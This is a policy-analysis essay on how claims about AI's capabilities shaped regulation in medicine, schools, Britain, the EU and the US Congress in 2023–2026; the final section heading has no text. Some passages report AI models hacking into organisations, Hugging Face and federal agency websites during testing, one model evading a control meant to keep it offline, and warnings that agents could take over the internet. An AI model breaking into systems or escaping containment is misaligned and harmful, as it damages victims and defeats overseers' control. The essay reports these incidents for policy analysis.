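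The doctors in the study were also generalists working alone, who would normally send such cases to a specialist. That comparison is fairly realistic for a remote clinic with no specialist, but it makes the AI look better than it would against the doctors at a large hospital. The patients were simulated, so they didn't forget symptoms or refuse a biopsy, and since nobody received treatment, the study could not measure whether anyone's health improved. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes well beyond this evidence.

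Other tests show that AI's performance depends heavily on the task. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases. All got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the other illnesses a doctor should consider, which matters most early on, when little is known. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro criticised a press release about another study for claiming that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The AI had given second opinions on a diagnosis, not made real-time decisions about patients.

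Nothing in these reports suggests that a law has kept MAI-DxO from patients. Microsoft plans to test it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. The test will cover emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Forbidding the system to diagnose patients unsupervised until that study is complete would probably do little harm, but it would be over-cautious to ban the study itself, because then nobody could find out whether patients were losing anything by going without the system.

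### Schools

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI in early September 2026. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that both policies grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools. New York City barred about 600,000 children in preschool through eighth grade from using generative AI for a year. Some high school students keep limited access through AI literacy lessons and monitored pilots, according to The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access*. Los Angeles restricted use by all students for the 2026–27 school year.

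There is no firm evidence for either banning AI in classrooms or using it widely. Research on its educational value is mixed, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Some studies found that personalised AI tutors improved learning, while others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The effect may therefore depend on whether AI explains the work to students or does it for them.

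The bans may also not prevent much AI use. Los Angeles removed access on the devices it issues to students, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, but many students have a phone. Klein adds that companies are building AI into so many digital tools that a ban is hard to enforce even at school. The bans may therefore block the more promising use, approved tutoring tools that a teacher can supervise, while students still ask a chatbot to write their essays at home.

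Until then, Los Angeles had let students aged 13 or over use approved tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's policy, K-12 Dive reports. Without a comparison between students under that rule and students with no access, nobody can say whether the old rule was better.

Both restrictions are temporary, and Tech Policy Press notes that each district has a year to develop a longer-term policy. A one-year pause can be worthwhile if the district learns something from it. Comparing New York's eighth-graders with its ninth-graders won't show much about the moratorium's effects, because ninth-graders are older and the city paired the moratorium with limits on screen time. Letting some randomly chosen schools keep a supervised tutoring program would give far clearer evidence.

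### Why people reject systems that do better

Lawmakers may restrict a useful system because they have seen it fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reaction its name and reports five experiments. In some of them, participants predicted how well business students would do on their course, and a statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants first saw how the model had performed, how a person had performed, both or neither, and then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person.

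It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a system after it makes a mistake. But participants in these experiments were wrong to judge the model against perfection instead of against the person, who made larger mistakes. Legislators can easily do the same, because a driverless car's crash makes national news and a similar crash by a human driver usually doesn't.

Later research limits the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. The Zurich students described earlier also chose a model's estimates somewhat more often when they could change them. Keeping a person in control may make people more willing to accept a good system, but reviewers also overturn correct outputs.

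Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not first watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out trusting a system and abandon it too quickly after an error. Experience can also increase trust. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, says that support for driverless cars surged in San Francisco as more people used them. If a city bans the cars, its residents have to judge them from news reports, which feature the failures. None of the experiments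 tested legislators.

### The technopanic argument

Some writers attribute over-caution to public alarm. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) document extreme rhetoric about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. They use "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology, and call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for such panics over AI. The term reflects a fear that alarming claims push lawmakers to write rules for the worst imaginable case, and that these rules suppress benefits nobody will notice are missing.

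Many past alarms were false, which gives the argument some support. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington security think tank CSIS, cites a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has about 8 billion. But a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the ones that were right, such as early warnings about asbestos. The essay also mentions a pundit's 2019 prediction about deaths in the next pandemic, and whether or not the number was sound, a pandemic that killed millions began within months.

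Alarm about AI can also serve someone's interests. City Journal argues that established businesses often drive hostility to technology, and notes that a drivers' group supported by Uber cheered when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reversed course on driverless vehicles. The open letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages work best against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues did roughly this kind of research when they tested 18 messages, though companies test their advertising in the same way.

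The weakest step in the argument is the claim that alarm leads to regulation. In the survey experiments described earlier, frightening texts changed people's beliefs about AI much more than their support for regulation. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill a few months after the primer appeared, but the governor vetoed it. Alarm may affect regulation more slowly, through years of news coverage, but its effect would then be hard to separate from the effect of the events being reported.

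Nobody sees the benefits lost to caution or the disasters it averts. Patients never learn that a banned system would have correctly diagnosed or misdiagnosed them. Researchers can estimate both the benefits and the harms of a system that is already in use somewhere, as they have for Waymo's cars. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no record to work from, so neither side of the debate can count the losses.

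Predictions of what a rule will cost also need checking, particularly when they come from the companies it would bind. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The prediction was too high for 14 and too low for only three. However, costs often came in low because the rule had less effect than expected, which suggests that its benefits had been overestimated as well.

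### Have AI rules reduced useful AI?

There is little direct evidence that rules written specifically for AI have kept people from useful systems. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and the Minneapolis ordinance never took effect. Los Angeles clearly reduced access, but it is uncertain whether students lost anything of value.

The clearest measured effect comes from a privacy dispute in Italy, where the data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around the block. The study measured the sudden loss of a tool that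 people already relied on, so it is weak evidence about products that companies never launch because of a rule.

Governments can keep driverless cars off roads much more easily than they can keep chatbots off phones, so over-caution about driverless cars is more likely to do lasting harm. That harm should also be easier to measure, because cities adopt different rules at different times and police record injuries in all of them. Researchers could compare injury rates in cities that allow driverless taxis with rates in similar cities that don't, if every company published its mileage, as Waymo does.

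## How did claims about AI's powers affect policy in Britain and the European Union?

In 2023, warnings about AI's powers helped persuade the British government to host an international summit and set up a state institute to test frontier models, but not to pass a law. The European Union wrote rules for such models, partly because ChatGPT did not fit the law it was already drafting. It has since postponed other parts of that law. Late technical standards and worries about competitiveness explain most of the delay, though critics blame AI hype.

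### Britain's change of course in 2023

In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". For the next five years British governments left existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI. A government white paper published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, kept this approach. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models (large models that can do many different tasks) because rules might stifle innovation.

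Eight months later Britain was leading an international effort on AI safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how this happened. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month they met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed how severe the risk was, and argued that Britain could lead a summit. In June Sunak announced one.

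Sunak also shifted the focus of a £100 million taskforce to safety. The government had created it that spring to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models. To lead it, he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build AGI. At the November summit at Bletchley Park, 29 signatories, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, which tests advanced models so that the government is not surprised by their abilities.

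Cheung (2025) argues in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis in which AI was framed as a threat to humanity. The taskforce is good evidence for this, because its job changed after the warnings while its budget stayed the same. Studying the ideas behind a policy can show how ministers justified it, but they may have had other reasons too. Sunak wanted a global role for Britain after Brexit, and the 2018 Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on AI ethics. Without the extinction warnings, he might still have hosted an AI summit, but probably with a different focus.

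Despite the sense of crisis, the British government did not legislate. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He thus treated uncertainty about AI as a reason both to test it and to put off a law. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but said that the existing approach was enough for now.

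Before the summit, Dan McQuillan, an academic at Goldsmiths in London, told a parliamentary committee that the white paper's enthusiasm for adopting AI matched the hype around language models and had little evidence behind it. He also complained that the summit's organisers cited existential threats while ignoring more mundane harms. If both criticisms are right, hype supported both the light-touch policy and the turn to safety, so hype alone can't explain why policy shifted from one to the other.

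The institute could be worth having even if the warnings were exaggerated, because it lets the government measure AI's abilities without relying on companies' descriptions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised how quickly the institute's staff could test his company's models. But no statute requires companies to give the institute access to their models, so it depends on their cooperation.

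### Labour's promise and the institute's new name

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government mentioned such rules in its first legislative programme but did not introduce a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Peter Kyle, who had called Sunak "inaction man" after Bletchley, became technology secretary and urged ministers to show humility towards companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state. Shearer and Davies (2026) describe the new government's tone as "bullish and deferential".

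In February 2025 Britain followed the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the next major AI summit, in Paris. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, connect the decision to the government's main aim, economic growth. Days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

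Ministers still believed in AI's powers. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the greatest force for change in the world right now" and wanted Britain to profit from it. The institute kept working on the most dangerous abilities and moved away from bias, a harm that ordinary systems already cause. The new name is therefore poor evidence that Britain had come to see the warnings of 2023 as hype.

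By late 2026 Britain still had no general AI statute, and ControlAI's bill against superintelligence was unlikely to change that. Pressure for legislation may instead come from job losses. *AI can be a growth driver* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the architect of the government's AI plan worries about a popular backlash if people lose their jobs to AI.

### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI mainly by use. A system for ranking job applicants would face strict duties, and one for recommending films would face few. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because people could use it for both tasks and many others.

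In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose AI, who would have to give information to companies building products on their systems. It exempted open-source systems. Negotiators then created a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", initially defined as those whose training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ calculations a second. It reaches the threshold after

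$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

Only a handful of models had crossed this threshold when negotiators proposed it, but the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a leading model would use 64 times as much three years later, and many less advanced models would also cross the threshold. The threshold measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so it rests on the assumption that more computing power brings more danger.

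A legislator who thinks of ChatGPT as an error-prone product could easily support the information duties, because a bank that builds on a model needs to know the model's faults. The systemic-risk category makes sense only if the most capable models may be dangerous whatever their intended use. By then, according to Boine, officials were consulting researchers who feared much more powerful systems. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts her speech with Commission documents from 2021, which did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. The speech came too late to influence Parliament's amendment in June, but fears of extinction may have affected the negotiations that autumn.

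The Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to apply later. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have since joined members of the European Parliament in asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference that when governments negotiated the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected this "already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She was arguing for a more flexible budget and did not call for lighter AI rules. The EU had allocated 90% of its money in advance, and she gave AI, then natural disasters, as examples of changes that nobody could have planned for.

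The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the forecast was based on. The Commission eventually supplied statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. In November more than 70 scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to withdraw the remark. Their letter called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes. The scientists argued that she was undermining Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating such claims without independent checks.

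A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was saying only that progress was faster than in older forecasts, not predicting human-level AI the following year (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This claim was weaker than von der Leyen's, which had included a date.

The signatories were right about her evidence, because claims by three executives who sell AI or the chips it runs on are a poor basis for a public forecast, even if the forecast proves accurate. The scientists' own view of AI has held up less well. They stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. About a year later, Levent Alpöge used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though AI still fell short of Epoch's standard for office work.

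Consulting independent experts might not have produced a better forecast. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a result like that proof to take decades, so they were far more cautious than von der Leyen. She could have given a range of forecasts and said that experts disagreed. That would have supported her case for a flexible budget at least as well, because uncertainty makes spending harder to plan.

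Another commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, who is responsible for research, made a claim that was easier to check. She said in a speech that AI was increasing patents. The Commission cited an article in *Nature* as support, but the news outlet Science|Business found that the article did not mention AI's effect on patents.

### What does "AI first" mean?

In October 2025 the European Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy*, a plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI. The strategy promotes an "AI first policy" and sets aside about €1 billion for its measures. The EESC, an EU advisory body, describes the strategy as a shift "from regulation to application".

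In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Kris Shrishak, who signed the scientists' letter, and Abeba Birhane (2025) argue that the policy is a product of hype and imposes AI on people "regardless of merit". They quote the European Commission's definition, under which organisations consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. But they leave out the end of the sentence, which adds that organisations should carefully consider the technology's benefits and risks. The policy also encourages organisations to consider AI without obliging them to use it. In medicine, the strategy would fund screening centres that test AI in real clinics, which would provide evidence that simulated diagnosis cannot.

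"AI first" can still distort decisions. A manager who must always consider AI, but need not consider hiring another caseworker or simplifying a form, will probably buy more AI than the problem requires. The Commission also treats low use as something to fix, noting that only 13.5% of EU businesses use AI. Low use is a problem only if the other 86.5% would benefit from AI. Those non-users include companies that tried AI and found too many errors, as well as companies that never looked at it.

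Another 2025 Commission plan supports Shrishak and Birhane's argument better than Apply AI does. In it, the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", a forecast that can be used to justify spending on computing centres. Apply AI relies mostly on arguments about competitiveness and reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

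### Why did the EU postpone its rules?

Six weeks after publishing the strategy, the Commission proposed to delay and soften parts of the AI Act. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
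|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The postponed duties include human oversight, which Article 14 requires. The Omnibus also weakened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. But it added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the Omnibus did not suspend the Act's existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

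The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, thinks hype influenced the proposal. Her paper *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (2026) describes an "innovation narrative" in which AI means progress and rules only obstruct it. She argues that large companies can spread this view because they produce much of the research that regulators rely on. Her best example is a set of changes to data protection law that the Commission proposed in the same package. These would let developers process sensitive personal data to build and run AI systems but not other software, so a system that makes deepfakes might benefit while a conventional program used in life-saving medical research would not.

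This difference is hard to justify by the risks involved. But a government that wanted European AI companies to catch up with American ones might make the same exception without believing any exaggerated claim about AI. Ruschemeier accepts that geopolitics, changing political majorities and economic trends also contributed to the deregulation.

#### Late standards

The AI Act sets general requirements, and technical standards are supposed to specify how companies can meet them. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and several governments were late in naming the authorities that would supervise compliance. Enforcing the duties on time would have left companies guessing how to comply. This is a good reason for a delay, but it does not explain the weaker duty on staff training or the concessions to larger companies.

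Pressure for a delay had also begun before the deadline passed. In July 2025, civil society groups were already using EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) to oppose a proposal to "stop the clock". People following the work may have known by then that the standards would be late, but some who wanted a delay probably had other reasons too.

#### Competitiveness

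Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report in 2024 on Europe's economic weakness, and von der Leyen adopted it as a plan for action. The European Commission proposed the new law in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Officials said there that they wanted companies to be more competitive and Europe to "pursue an AI-first approach safely". The aim of competitiveness explains the concessions to companies better than the missing standards do.

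The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond technical changes. In terms of the threshold formula, the Commission estimated the saving in $r$, the cost of the rules, but not the losses that the rules would have prevented during the extra months, such as the harm to a person whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027.

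#### American pressure

President Trump has complained about EU fines on American technology companies. In March 2025 former negotiators of the AI Act objected to changes in a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had insisted that the EU "cannot transact on human rights [or] democracy and values", as Fortune (2025) reported. Commissioners would probably deny giving in to pressure whether or not they had done so, so her statement is weak evidence that the EU resisted it.

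The final law is better evidence of whether Washington dictated the delay. If it had, the main beneficiaries should have been the American companies that build the leading general-purpose models. But the deadlines for their duties as model builders did not change, though these companies may still gain from the delay when they sell high-risk systems. American pressure may also have made European politicians keener to build their own AI. When Anthropic halted access to two of its models in June 2026, the Commission saw this as another sign that Europe needed technological sovereignty, and said that existing EU laws on AI could help manage the risks (Euronews (2026)).

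The EU thus kept its rules for the models at the centre of the superintelligence debate and postponed those for systems that sort job applicants. O'Shaughnessy warned of a similar imbalance in the Carnegie essay. But the missing standards are a simpler explanation for the delay, because they concerned the high-risk duties that the EU postponed.

### Can cases like these show what caused a policy?

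On 31 July 2026 the EU announced 38 extra staff for its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on the same day that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. OpenAI had announced a similar incident days before. A reader might naturally conclude that these incidents prompted the new team.

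But the incidents probably did not cause the hiring, though they may have made the announcement more newsworthy. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had already estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks and could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. That left 38, the number the Commission announced eight months later. The EU had also set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement well before the incidents.

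The same caution applies to the claim that von der Leyen's speech led to the Omnibus. The Irish campaigners' request for documents showed where one sentence came from, which is better evidence than timing, but not that any rule depended on it. Drafts and minutes from before and after a meeting could be stronger evidence of influence. For example, if British officials' notes from April 2023 described a summit about trade and jobs, and those from June described one about extinction, it would be much easier to argue that the meeting with the three company heads caused the change.

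The same extinction warnings reached London and Brussels in 2023 but led to different policies. Britain, which had a new taskforce with money to spend, set up an institute, while the EU added clauses to a law it had not yet finished. Case studies by Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly suggest that framing is one of several factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. Others include who has the authority to act and whether the main parties' incentives align. Sunak could call a summit and redirect a taskforce without a new law. Binding rules would have required a bill, months of parliamentary time and a willingness to upset companies whose investment the government wanted.

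## What did the US Congress do after the extinction warnings of September 2026?

By early December 2026, three months after people at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, Congress had not passed a safety standard for frontier models. The warnings led dozens of members to call for urgent action within three days. But the leaders who choose which bills get a vote did not want new rules, the House had only four working days left before the midterm elections, and President Trump called the danger a hoax.

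### Before the warnings

Until September, much of the argument in Congress about AI was over whether to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on those laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order from Trump's White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed. The order could penalise those states, but cancelling their laws would take an act of Congress.

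Six House members, three from each party, proposed a federal AI bill in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their draft, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage.

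Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A full year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company at the threshold but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The fine would therefore deter the smallest companies covered far more than the largest.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". Trahan's office answered that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

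A three-year limit on the states matters more the faster AI changes. A legislator who expects AI to keep improving as fast as it recently has in mathematics has good reason to worry, because Congress might not update its own rules in time. A legislator concerned mainly about faulty benefits software has much less reason to worry about the limit, since the draft would not restrict state laws on how AI is used.

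Eleven AI bills had come out of committee before the warnings, but none had reached the House floor. Few of the senior aides Punchbowl News polled in April had expected any of them to.

### The warnings and the proposals

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his shares in the company when he left. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees then backed him up. One, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen within a few years.

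The employees' support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected recruit, and warnings that cost the speaker money deserve more weight than warnings that earn it. But Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe. His colleagues could confirm that the belief is sincere and fairly common at Anthropic, but their support doesn't show that the belief is correct.

Other events had already raised concern about AI. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. Congress's quick reaction suggests that Coxon's post prompted it, but the post might have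 attracted far less attention without the hacks.

Most of the members who called for action were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. They disagreed about what to do, as the proposals circulating at the time show.

| Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House, both parties) | Public safety plans from large developers, and three years of preemption |
| Lieu and Moran (House, both parties) | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |
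| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate, both parties) | A testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy |
| Thune and Klobuchar (Senate, both parties) | An unpublished bill building on their earlier one about innovation and accountability |
| Sanders and Casar (planned) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

Several of these ideas were older than the warnings. The Obernolte–Trahan draft dated from June, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill a year earlier. The warnings seem to have drawn attention to existing bills more than they produced new ones, with the planned pause as the clearest exception.

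Not everyone who supported strict controls was pessimistic about AI. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, responded to the warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking. Someone can want a shutdown power without expecting to use it, just as a factory owner installs an emergency stop as a precaution.

A few members reacted against the warnings. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring lawmakers extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". That response makes sense for someone already sure that a claim is false, who can learn from it only about the person making it. One lawmaker's remark can't show how common the reaction was. The same lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better.

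### Why the leaders said no

On 14 September Trump rejected the warnings, writing that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes these posts and reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, agreed with Trump that alarm about AI was excessive.

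Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but people who think that AI companies issue warnings for profit may also find it hard to answer.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called AI "serious" and said it should be safe, but he thought the companies could police themselves, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said, adding that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

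Johnson's argument about China applies to a pause, which only one of the five proposals included. Publishing a safety plan or letting the Department of Energy test a model would not stop a company from developing AI, though a shutdown order would. He could reply that many small burdens add up to a large one, but he would then have to show how large each burden is.

Altman's comments also point to a problem with self-regulation. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors that don't, so a chief executive may sincerely want everybody to slow down and still carry on at full speed. Telling companies to slow down if they want to doesn't remove this competitive pressure. Altman asked the government to help with it through international coordination.

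Senate Republicans were less united. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disputed the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later turn into law. John Thune, the majority leader, was still working on his bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and doubted that it would "get any traction". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week.

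Trump had a better point when he said that his government already held great power over AI companies. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and in June he had signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A president who took the danger seriously could do a good deal without Congress, but discretionary power gives little protection if the president thinks the danger is a hoax. Hawley was glad that officials were already doing some testing informally, but he wanted a law to guarantee that it would continue.

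### A grander name and lighter rules

On 29 September Trump and Johnson hosted a lunch at the White House for the heads of the largest technology companies. AI had become a more pressing subject after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three US federal agencies. The day before the lunch, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its latest model (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*). Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks. Afterwards Trump praised "tremendous self-regulation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). The vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

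#### The accord

That evening Trump published a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he had signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
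2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. An independent outside auditor who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

This list is sensible, and it includes outside audits, which California's frontier law does not require. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, so a company that drops its auditor breaks no new rule. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

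Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the measures were already standard at the companies that signed. They had not always worked; the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a control meant to keep it off the internet. The useful parts of the accord are therefore those that would reveal such failures, but there the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

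#### The order

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. Until Congress changes the statute, "super intelligence" has the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence".

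That legal definition is very broad, covering roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people. A program that filters spam or ranks benefit claims would fit it. An official may now have to use the term "super intelligence" for a system that can barely read a scanned form, while researchers use almost the same word for something far more capable than any public model.

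Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. If their bill relied on the government's new vocabulary, it would ban spam filters, so they will have to write their own definition. A minister or journalist abroad who reads that an American agency has bought a "super intelligence" system may also wrongly conclude that the agency has superintelligence.

Trump justified the change by saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had first suggested the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, and he polled the public on his own social network, where the name won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

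The grander name therefore came with lighter rules, though it did not cause them. Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office in 2025, when he revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight. In September he talked about both AI's power and a race, a combination that favours few rules at home. The episode is a clear counterexample to the idea that politicians who talk up AI's powers will want to control it. Oddly, Trump had also dismissed the danger as a hoax two weeks before he named the technology after the thing people feared.

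### The calendar and the election

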